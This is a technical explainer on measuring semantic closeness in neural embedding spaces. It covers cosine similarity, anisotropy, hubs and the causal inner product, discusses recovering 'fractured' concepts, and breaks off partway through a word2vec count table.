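# Do similar concepts lie close together in embedding spaces? The evidence, how it is measured, and what it means for fractured concepts

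## Embeddings, similar meanings and fractured concepts

In machine learning, an embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network uses to represent an item such as a word, sentence or image. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers locate a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, where distances and angles can still be calculated exactly. Items with similar meanings tend to lie near each other in such spaces. Some researchers also argue that networks often learn a single concept in several disconnected pieces, and they call such a concept fractured. If both claims are true, nearness might offer a way to find the pieces and join them. Whether it does depends on which vectors one compares, how one measures nearness, and where in the network the concept is split.

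### Four kinds of vector

A large language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, starts from a table with one vector for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* puts the length of each vector at 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3 and 12,288 in OpenAI's GPT-3. The individual numbers mean little on their own, but training gives words with similar associations similar vectors, so "dog" ends up closer to "cat" than to "chair". The article compares the result to a map whose coordinates refer only to each other, not to any outside territory. For the same reason, researchers can't compare the vectors of two separately trained networks number by number, but they can compare the patterns of similarity within each network.

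The vectors in this table are fixed, so the word "chicken" has the same one in every sentence, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A fixed vector can't capture what a word like "it" refers to, because that depends on the sentence. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" means the road. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, handles this by passing each token's vector through a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. Each layer draws in information from other tokens and adds its result to the running vector. The running vector at a given layer for a particular input is called an activation, so the same word has different activations at different layers and in different contexts.

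A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence as one vector. A common method is to average the activations of the sentence's tokens. Developers often train embedding models further on pairs of sentences, pulling paraphrases together and pushing unrelated sentences apart. Closeness between paraphrases is more informative in a network trained only to predict words, because it was not explicitly trained to place them close together.

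The last kind of vector is the output vector (or unembedding vector), and there is one for each token in the vocabulary. To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final activation, number by number, with each output vector, adds up the products to get a score for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities. Many models reuse the input table for the output vectors, while others learn a separate one. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), a set of lecture notes, shows how what a person would call one concept, the change from man to woman, can have two different vectors. On the output side, it is the output vector of "woman" minus that of "man". On the input side, it is the activation the model computes after reading "She is the monarch of England," minus the one after the same words with "He". A result about one of these vectors does not automatically carry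 over to the other.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors v and w:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors' matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the length of v. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

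Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with very simple vectors, made by counting how often certain words turn up near a target word in Wikipedia. With only two of their counts, for "pie" and "computer", each word becomes a point on a sheet of paper: "cherry" at (442, 2), "digital" at (5, 1670) and "information" at (5, 3325). Arrows from the origin to "digital" and "information" both run almost exactly along the computer axis, less than a tenth of a degree apart, and their cosine is 1.00 to two decimal places. The arrow to "cherry" runs along the pie axis, and its cosine with "information" is about 0.006. (With a third count, for "data", the textbook's values are 0.996 and 0.018.)

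Straight-line distance separates the same three points less clearly. "Digital" is 1,655 units from "information" and 1,724 from "cherry", which is almost as close. This happens because "information" has much higher counts than "digital", so its arrow is twice as long. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only direction.

An item's nearest neighbour is the other item with the highest cosine similarity to it. Sorting the vocabulary by cosine similarity to a word lists that word's neighbours, nearest first. In one widely used set of word vectors, the list for "frog" begins with "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana" and "lizard" ("litoria", "leptodactylidae" and "rana" are names of frog groups). But every word has a nearest neighbour, even one that resembles nothing else in the vocabulary, so a ranking alone cannot show that any words are close together.

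### Features and sparse autoencoders

An activation represents many properties of the input at once. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one of these properties, such as a photograph containing a dog's head. Features often don't have separate neurons, or even directions at right angles to each other. Bau describes experiments with very small artificial networks that explain why. When each property was rarely present and the network was nonlinear, the network learned to represent more features than the space had dimensions, so their directions had to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

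To pull the features apart again they train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature fires on this input (zero or more), and b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps nearly all the f's at zero. The method rests on the assumption that an activation is approximately a sparse linear combination of base concepts, which Zhong (2026) sets out in a university lecture, *Linear representation hypothesis, feature superposition*. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, so the resulting features depend on those choices as well as on the network.

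### Fractured and entangled concepts

The terms come from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), a position paper by Kumar, Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. They argue against the assumption that a network which performs well must have good internal representations. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce representations with two defects.

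A representation is fractured when the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces. The pieces are redundant, in that the network uses different ones in different contexts when one instance would work for all. A representation is entangled when behaviours that should be independent influence each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. The ideal is a "unified factored representation", with one unbroken function for each capability and no interference between capabilities.

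Their example of both defects is counting. If a network counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another that shares nothing with it, its concept of counting is fractured. If the kind of object also interferes with the count, the concept is entangled too.

Kumar and colleagues give a real example from GPT-3. Asked how many things someone has who owns 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, the model answered 9 in all three trials. Asked the same about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that the model used different procedures for different objects, but that claim is too strong for six answers to two questions. A single adding procedure that received poorer information about ducks and geese would fail in the same way, and only examining the inside of the network could distinguish the two explanations. GPT-4 no longer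 makes the mistake, and Kumar and colleagues are more careful in explaining why. They say the procedures may have merged, or broader training data may have covered these cases while the fracture remained.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, defines fracture more loosely, as leaving *related* concepts disconnected. Dogs and cats are related concepts, but there is good reason for a network to keep them apart. That reason doesn't apply to two copies of counting, which are the same concept. The question of recovery comes from the 2025 definition, one concept in several pieces, because it implies that there is a single concept to recover.

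The factored half of the ideal can be described geometrically. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), independent parts of a situation occupy subspaces (groups of directions) at right angles to each other. Three independent parts with ten possible states each need 3 × 9 = 27 dimensions in this form, while a representation with a separate dimension for every combination needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. A change within one subspace also leaves the others unchanged, which isn't possible when the parts are entangled.

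### Three places where a concept can split

A concept can be fractured in a researcher's description of a network, in the network's activations, or in its weights, which are the connection strengths that training adjusts.

The description is split when a sparse autoencoder lists several features for something the network represents as one concept. The autoencoder might have one feature for counting fruit and another for counting building materials, while the network uses a single direction, or a single smooth surface, for both. The researcher then needs to improve the description, because nothing in the network needs repair.

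A split in the activations means one meaning occupies separate regions of the space. For example, the total "nine" might lie in one region when the sentence is about bricks and in a distant one when it is about apples. A later layer that reads only the first region would then miss the total when the sentence is about apples.

A split in the weights means that separate mechanisms perform the same function. Kumar and colleagues mostly have this kind of split in mind. They locate a network's representations in its circuitry, and their main experiment tests the effect of changing individual weights in two networks that draw the same skull through very different internal steps. They explicitly distinguish this approach from earlier work that varied inputs or activations.

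A split in one of these places does not imply a split in another. Two unconnected mechanisms for addition can produce their answers at the same point in activation space, and no measure of nearness there would reveal the fracture. Conversely, a single mechanism can work on activations that lie far apart, because each activation also encodes other information about its sentence. Most evidence about nearness concerns embeddings, activations and dictionary features, so it is only indirect evidence about the weights.

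### From nearness to recovery

The argument for using nearness to recover fractured concepts runs in four steps:

1. Things with similar meanings lie close together in a network's embedding space.
2. The pieces of one fractured concept are things with similar meanings.
3. So the pieces lie close together.
4. So one can find them by searching among near neighbours, and join them into one representation that works in new contexts.

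This inference draws on several literatures, and no single work makes the whole argument. Research on word vectors and comparisons with human judgements of similarity are relevant to the first step, and research on features is relevant to the middle ones. The idea of fracture comes from Kumar and colleagues. The remedies they discuss are more data, a better order of learning, changes to the network or its training, and more open-ended search, but they do not include looking for the pieces among near neighbours.

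The second step is the most open to doubt. Word vectors become similar largely because the words occur in similar contexts. For example, "dog" and "cat" can both fill the gap in a sentence about hiring a pet sitter, but "chair" cannot. The pieces of a fractured concept are, by definition, used in different contexts. The process that draws synonyms together may therefore do little to draw a brick-counter and an apple-counter together, and the brick-counter may end up closer to other things about bricks. How far meaning can outweigh context has to be tested by experiment.

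The search in the last step can also find too much. "Dog" and "cat" are neighbours but not pieces of one concept, and a method that merged every close pair would destroy distinctions the network needs. Even when the search finds true pieces of one concept, they still have to be joined. Kumar and colleagues compare joining them to owning two overlapping maps and suddenly realising that they show the same place. They write that people seem able to reorganise what they know in this way without new information, but that current language models have no clear counterpart to this ability. They expect that unifying a concept after training would take a lot of resources, if it is possible at all.

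Two tests can show whether an attempt at recovery has worked. In the first, identification, the joined representation must pick out the concept in contexts that weren't used to build it. For example, a direction for "nine" built from sentences about bricks and apples should also respond to nine votes or nine days, but not to eight votes or days. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations.

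However, a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. The test of intervention therefore requires that inserting or changing the joined representation alters the output wherever the concept is used. Replacing "nine" with "eight" should change the answer whether the question is about bricks, apples or votes. This test is needed because, as *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out, two representations can agree on all observations and still disagree under intervention. The change should also be selective. In the work on directions for man and woman that Bau discusses, a vector counts as representing a concept only if adding it leaves the probabilities of independent concepts unchanged. For example, switching "he" to "she" should not also turn English into French.

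An intervention that tests for a split in the weights has to change the mechanism itself. If two separate adding mechanisms both produce the answer "nine", overwriting that answer afterwards would change the output everywhere but leave both mechanisms as they were. A stricter test is to improve how the network adds in one setting and see whether it also adds better in another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network that does arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, so learning a better method in calculus would not improve its physics.

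## How closeness is measured, and when the measure misleads

To test whether things with similar meanings lie close together, a researcher compares two sets of similarities for the same items, one from the network's vectors and one from an outside source such as people's ratings. The resulting score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance. Choices at each stage can change the result, and some common ones make unrelated things look almost identical.

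### Items, vectors and distances

A researcher first chooses a list of items, such as 200 nouns, and decides which vector will represent each one: its row in the input table, its output vector, or its activation at some layer in some sentence. Even the input table can mislead, because language models split many words into several tokens. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the input tables of six language models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and averaged the token vectors for words with more than one token. The averages for words such as "magnetic" and "magnetize" all included the vector for "magnet", so these words looked similar regardless of what the network had learned about them. Shravan therefore also reported results without that family of words.

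The layer matters too, because a cosine that is unusually high at one layer may be ordinary at the next. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports the average cosine between randomly sampled words at each layer of several Llama models. In all of them, this average rose sharply at the second layer and then fell.

Cosine similarity and straight-line distance put neighbours in the same order when all the vectors have length 1, because then |u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) (Bouhsine, 2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*). Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between matching coordinates, without squaring them. A rank-based measure sorts each vector's coordinates by size and compares the two orders, so the largest coordinate counts only as the largest, however much larger it is than the rest.

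The outside standard can be a set of human ratings, a taxonomy or a table of co-occurrences. In a taxonomy, similarity depends on how many steps separate two items in the tree. For co-occurrence, researchers often use pointwise mutual information, log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], where p(a, b) is the probability of finding words a and b near each other, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of finding each word. The value is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance.

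Co-occurrence tables and taxonomies can disagree about which concepts are close. "Coffee" and "cup" often occur together, but a taxonomy of objects puts "cup" nearer to "bucket". Language models learn from co-occurrence, so matching a co-occurrence table is weaker evidence that a network groups things by meaning than matching a taxonomy is.

### Turning similarities into a score

Neighbour overlap is the simplest statistic. For each item, one lists the k nearest neighbours according to the network (set A) and according to the outside standard (set B), and calculates the Jaccard index:

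J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J of two lists is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five with three items in common have J = 3/7, or about 0.43.

Shravan's results show two ways in which neighbour lists can mislead. The five nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3's input table are all variants of "run" with a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark, so "running", "runner" and "ran" don't make the list. Such variants made up about two thirds of the neighbours in the word families without the fragment problem, so it makes sense to merge them before counting. Shravan also built vectors from the spelling of each token, without any training, and searched for neighbours in the vocabularies of the six models. The average overlap between two models' top-five lists was still 0.48, which shows that a high overlap can come from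 spelling alone.

A second approach compares whole similarity matrices. With n items there are m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. One ranks the pairs from most to least similar in each of the two matrices and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σδ² / (m(m² − 1))

where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A single broad division can be enough to produce a high correlation. If a list contains animals and tools, a network that only separates the two groups will score well, so researchers should also calculate the correlation within each group.

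Cluster agreement measures whether the network's vectors fall into the right groups. Suppose the true groups are {cat, dog, horse} and {car, bus, train}, and a clustering program finds {cat, dog} and {horse, car, bus, train}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the two groupings agree on 10, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. That is 67%, but much of the agreement is luck. The adjusted Rand index corrects for it:

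ARI = (a − bc/m) / ((b + c)/2 − bc/m)

Here a is the number of pairs that share a group in both groupings (4), b is the number that share a true group (6), c is the number that share one of the program's groups (7), and m is the total number of pairs (15). By chance alone, a would average 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The average of b and c is 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

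### What chance would give

For any of these statistics, a researcher can shuffle the item labels many times and recalculate the score each time to see what scores chance would produce. This matters most for similarity matrices, because their entries are not independent. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and moving one item's vector changes 99 of them. Shuffling whole items preserves this dependence, while a standard significance test would treat the 4,950 entries as independent and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

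Accuracy is easier to interpret when the highest possible score is known. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) collected short definitions of concepts from 125 people, turned them into sentence embeddings, and used these to predict which things each person would include under a concept. The predictions were right 63.0% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, and inconsistency in the answers limits accuracy to 89.3%, so the embeddings covered about a third of the range between chance and the maximum.

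The cosine between two vectors that point in random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. If both vectors have length 1 and the space is rotated so that one lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, which is the variance of the cosine. For d = 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.044 and 0.044.

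A search for neighbours needs a stricter baseline, because it picks the largest of many cosines. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. If its token vectors were random, the cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour would still typically be about 0.1.

### A direction that every vector shares

Real vectors often break the assumption behind that calculation, because they all lean in a common direction. Researchers call this anisotropy. Three invented vectors show what it does to cosines:

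- cat (10, 1, 0)
- dog (10, 0.8, 0.6)
- car (10, −1.8, −0.6)

The cosine is about 0.998 for cat and dog and 0.960 for cat and car, so even cat and car appear almost identical. Nearly all of this similarity comes from the first coordinate, which is 10 for all three. Centring removes this shared part by subtracting the average vector, (10, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 1, 0) for cat, (0, 0.8, 0.6) for dog and (0, −1.8, −0.6) for car. The cosines are now 0.80 for cat and dog and −0.95 for cat and car.

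Centred vectors always add up to zero, so in a set of three some must point away from each other, and the −0.95 does not mean that a car is the opposite of a cat. For n centred vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.5 for three items and about −0.001 for a thousand. It is safer to estimate the average vector from a large sample of the vocabulary than from the few items in the test.

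*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to measure the shared direction. One is the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs. The other is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is close to 1 when a common direction dominates. Without the division, a model can appear more anisotropic just because its vectors are longer. Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as roughly 60 times more anisotropic than Llama-3.2-1B because its average input vector has length 21.99, against 0.35. But GPT-OSS-120B has much longer vectors overall, and the average cosine between pairs is only 0.05, compared with 0.13 in the Llama model.

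The shared direction is weak in the input tables of the largest models Shravan tested. The average cosine is 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02 in Qwen3-32B. It reaches 0.45 only in SmolLM2-135M, the smallest of the six models.

Activations, by contrast, shared a common direction at every layer of the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma 2 models tested in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports figures for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2, based on the average activation for each token. At GPT-2's last layer, these averages typically lie only 0.3 times as far from their common centre as the centre lies from the origin. In the deeper layers of Gemma 2, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7. If the tokens deviate from the centre in unrelated directions, a ratio of r implies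 an average cosine between tokens of about 1/(1 + r²), or roughly 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.7 for Gemma 2. The newest models in these studies date from 2024.

*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts how researchers learned that word vectors spread almost evenly around a centre that has drifted away from the origin. They first thought the vectors were crowded into a narrow cone, until Biś and colleagues showed the off-centre pattern in 2021. In 2025 Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk traced the drift to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and specifically to the running average of squared gradients that Adam uses to scale each update. On this account, the direction that the vectors share because of the drift is a by-product of training and carries little meaning, which is a good reason to subtract it.

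### Dominant dimensions

Centring is not enough when the vectors also *differ* from each other mainly along one or two directions. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders (networks that turn text into vectors) on seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. For each encoder, Parupudi calculated the Spearman correlation between the similarity scores and the labels. Five of the encoders show that a shared direction and a dominant dimension are separate problems:

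| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |

The first three are plain language models, and the last two had extra training to bring similar sentences together. E5-large gives random sentences a higher cosine than Mistral-7B does, yet across a group of ten encoders that includes E5-large, no alternative measure beat cosine by more than 0.001 on average. An offset that raises all cosines together mostly preserves their order.

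In the other nine encoders, a single dimension held more than 1% of the variance. Cosine's average correlation with the labels was only 0.324 in these encoders, against 0.602 in the group of ten, and a rank-based measure did better than cosine by 0.053. When Parupudi removed the ten directions with the most variance, cosine improved to 0.417, which closed a third of the gap between the two groups, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the dominant directions were responsible for most of it. In the group of ten, removing the ten directions with the most variance lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried information about meaning. Removal therefore helps only where a few directions dominate.

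Dominant dimensions also widen the range of cosines that occur by chance. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses. It equals (Σsᵢ)² / Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. For centred vectors, the standard deviation of cosines between random pairs is roughly 1 divided by the square root of this ratio. Mistral-7B has 4,096 dimensions, but its sentence vectors in Parupudi's data effectively used only about 16 of them (0.4%). That gives a standard deviation of about 0.25, compared with 0.016 for random vectors spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 is then only about 1.2 standard deviations above zero, rather than about 19. Random pairs of real vectors from the same network are therefore a better baseline than artificial vectors.

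### Hubs and frequent words

In spaces with many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, tend to appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. The average squared distance from a point x to the rest of a dataset equals |x − μ|² plus the total variance, where μ is the centre. A point slightly nearer to the centre is therefore slightly nearer to the other points on average. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because some other point is usually much closer. In hundreds of dimensions nearly all distances are about the same, so this small advantage can make a central point a nearest neighbour of many others. With cosine similarity, the points that align most closely with the direction the vectors share have the same advantage, and centring the data reduces it.

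Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, measured hubness in five language models. They listed each item's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many lists each item appeared in. The average is ten, and they called an item a hub if it appeared in at least 100. When they compared the final activations of 50,000 short passages, the hubs were neighbours of passages with quite different meanings. When they compared output vectors, most hubs were junk tokens, such as long runs of spaces in Pythia and "madeupword0000" in OPT. OLMo was a partial exception, since its output vectors showed little hubness once they were scaled to equal length.

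The networks make predictions by comparing an activation with the output vectors, and hubs did no harm in that comparison. The hubs were common tokens such as "the" and the comma, which are often the right prediction. When Pythia's top prediction on one dataset was a hub, it was correct 39% of the time, compared with 28% for other tokens. The harmful hubs appeared in comparisons that researchers make but the networks don't.

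Image networks have hubs as well. The mildest case tested in *GICDM* (2026) was photographs represented by Meta's DINOv2. Even there, the top 1% of images appeared in neighbour lists more than four times as often as average, and 10% appeared in none. A nearest-neighbour search for the pieces of a fractured concept would keep returning hubs and never return the images in that 10%.

One remedy is to accept two items as neighbours only if each is on the other's list. Another, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2018 for matching words across languages, penalises items that are close to everything:

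score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

where r(x) is the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours. A hub has a high r, which lowers its score with every other item.

Word frequency can also distort similarity. Parupudi cites Zhou and colleagues (2022), who found cosine unreliable for very frequent words, and Puccetti and colleagues (2022), who linked outsized dimensions to token frequency. Shravan cites Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that the leading directions among word vectors reflect frequency more than meaning. So two words may be close because both are rare. A fair test compares words of similar frequency, with random baseline groups matched for frequency too. This matching does not deal with hubs, because Nielsen and colleagues found no link between the frequency of the junk tokens and how often they appeared as neighbours.

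### Why training does not fix the angles

There is a more basic reason for caution. A language model's predictions do not determine the cosines between its vectors. Let λ be the final activation for a given context and γ the output vector of a token. The probability of the token is exp(λ·γ), divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. Now choose any invertible matrix A, replace λ by Aλ, and replace every γ by the inverse transpose of A times γ. The dot product is unchanged:

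(Aλ) · (A⁻ᵀγ) = λᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀγ = λ·γ

So every prediction stays the same, but the angles between the output vectors can change greatly. Suppose two tokens have output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and a context's activation is λ = (6, 2). The tokens' scores are 8 and 4. If we multiply the first coordinate of all output vectors by 3 and divide the first coordinate of all activations by 3, the output vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and λ becomes (2, 2). The scores are still 8 and 4, but the cosine between the two output vectors rises from 0 to 0.8. Swapping the multiplication and division would give a cosine of −0.8.

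Adding the same vector to every γ also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all scores in a given context by the same amount. Centring removes this second freedom but not the first. Training rewards a network only for its predictions, so it does not directly favour one set of angles over another. In practice, the starting values, the training algorithm and any penalty on large weights determine the angles. The resulting cosines can still be informative. On one standard set of sentence pairs, cosine had an average correlation of 0.479 with human ratings even across the nine encoders with dominant dimensions.

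Researchers disagree about how far the freedom extends inside a network. Hu and colleagues argue that it carries back to the activations at every layer. That is too strong a claim for most transformers, because each layer begins by rescaling the activation according to its overall size. An uneven stretch changes that size by a different factor for each input, and no fixed adjustment to the weights can undo this. Yao, Li and Liu argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that the freedom depends on where one reads the vector. Their example is attention, the step in which tokens exchange information. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the network uses only the dot products between queries and keys. Transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those dot products the same, so cosines between two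 queries are arbitrary. This change does not affect the running activations, so it does not invalidate cosines between them.

Some relations survive any such transformation. If the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", it remains parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem showing that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this general kind hold either in all models that make the same predictions or in none.

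Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved a related result for matrix factorisation, a simple method used in recommender systems. It assigns a vector to each user and each item, such as a film, and predicts a user's interest from their dot product. Stretching one dimension of the user vectors and shrinking the same dimension of the item vectors by the same factor doesn't change the predictions, but can change the cosines between items. If training penalises large values in the product of the two sets of weights, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one of these solutions makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so no film appears similar to any other. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the solution is unique except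 for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues add that nobody knows whether this unique solution gives the best similarities.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Different rescalings of the embeddings gave very different cosines between items, although the predictions were identical. To avoid this, they suggest training on cosine similarity directly, or comparing the model's predictions instead of its embeddings.

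Bouhsine replies that the fault lies with the training, not with cosine similarity. If the vectors must have length 1 *during* training, as in many sentence-embedding models, the optimiser can no longer stretch them freely. Normalising them afterwards does not help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions. Bouhsine's proof has a gap, since stretching one dimension and shrinking another can cancel out. For example, two vectors at 45° on either side of an axis can keep length 1 while the angle between them changes. This exception disappears with thousands of items pointing in varied directions, so the practical advice holds for models trained with length-1 vectors, but plain language models are not trained that way.

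### The causal inner product

Another remedy is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that the transformation can't alter. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a "causal inner product", in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, lie at right angles. In practice researchers calculate it from the output vectors:

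⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to multiplying every output vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the vocabulary the same variance in all directions, and then using the ordinary dot product.

If A transforms the output vectors, it also transforms their covariance, and the two effects cancel. In the example above, suppose the vocabulary originally has variance 1 along both axes and no correlation between them. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 raises its variance to 9. The product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is then 9/9 − 1 = 0, as it was before the stretch.

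This makes the similarities reproducible but does not guarantee that they match meaning. Dividing by the variance enlarges directions in which the vectors barely differ, including those that contain mostly noise. This kind of correction also brings the average angle between vectors close to 90° for almost any large collection, because it shrinks whatever direction they share. Hu and colleagues apply a similar correction to activations, using a matrix estimated from 100,000 activations per layer, and find that the average angle moves to 90°. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the corrected measure captures the underlying geometry, since almost any large collection would give the same result. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises a similar objection to the work of Park and colleagues, based on a control with arbitrary groups of words, which is discussed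 with the evidence on taxonomies.

### Two-dimensional plots

Many papers illustrate closeness with a scatter plot, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE converts the distances around each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then moves dots around a plane until their probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the resulting network on the plane. Both methods are designed to keep close neighbours together, even if that distorts larger distances.

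At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, but 2,049 points can in 2,048 dimensions. A two-dimensional plot of ten equally dissimilar concepts must therefore show some as closer than others. Because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the density around each point, tight and loose clusters can appear the same size, and the gaps between clusters need not reflect real distances. Changing the random start or the setting for the number of neighbours can also split one cluster into two or merge two clusters.

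Principal component analysis, which shows the two directions of greatest variance, avoids these effects, but those directions may not be the relevant ones. In Parupudi's PCA plot, GPT-2's sentence vectors collapse onto a line because one direction accounts for most of the variance.

If the activations for "nine" form two clusters on such a plot, the concept may be split, or the layout may have divided a single region. To check, one can compare the distances between two groups of activations in the full space with the distances within each group, then repeat the calculation after randomly reassigning the activations to the groups. The groups must be defined by something independent of the plot, such as whether the sentence was about bricks or apples, because the plot's clusters were already selected for being separate.

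## Word vectors: how shared contexts put similar words close together

Word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, is a program that learns one fixed vector for each word from a large collection of text. Language models have since replaced it for most purposes, but it is still easiest to see why similar words end up close together by looking at word2vec, because it learns only from which words occur near each other, and researchers can work out mathematically what its training produces.

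### Learning from neighbouring words

The idea behind word2vec, called the distributional hypothesis, goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. For example, a reader who sees an unfamiliar word in sentences about feeding something and taking it to the vet can infer, without a definition, that the word probably refers to an animal.

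The most popular version of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. It goes through the text and pairs each word with the words a few places to either side, which are its contexts. With a window of two places, "she fed the cat at home" gives "cat" the contexts "fed", "the", "at" and "home". Every word has two vectors, one (w) for its role as the word in the middle and another (c) for its role as a context of other words. From these the program estimates the probability that a pair really came from the text:

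σ(w · c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · c))

The larger the dot product, the closer this is to 1. If training only raised the probability of real pairs, it could succeed by making all the vectors long and pointing them the same way. So for each real pair the program also draws k contexts at random, favouring common words, and treats them as false. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · cₖ)

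where c₁ to cₖ are the vectors of the random contexts. After training, users normally keep the w vectors and ignore the others.

Training pushes the vectors for "cat" and "dog" in much the same direction without comparing the two words, because both vectors must have a high dot product with the context vectors of "fed" and "vet" and a low one with that of "engine". Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, find this explanation intuitive but know of no formal proof of it.

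### A compressed table of counts

What Levy and Goldberg could prove is which dot products the training aims for. Take one word and one context. Let n be the number of times they occur together, E the number of times chance alone would predict, and x the dot product of their vectors. Over the whole text, this pair contributes

n log σ(x) + kE log σ(−x)

to the total that training increases. The first term comes from the real pairs, and the second from the random draws that happen to pick this context. The sum is highest where its slope, nσ(−x) − kEσ(x), is zero. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals exp(x), that happens when exp(x) = n/(kE), or

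x = log(n/E) − log k

The first part, log(n/E), is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context. So word2vec searches for short vectors whose dot products reproduce a huge table of PMI values, all lowered by the same constant. This is called factorising the table.

A small invented example shows how this brings words together. Suppose a text contains these counts:

| | fed | vet | engine | Total |
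|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| dog | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
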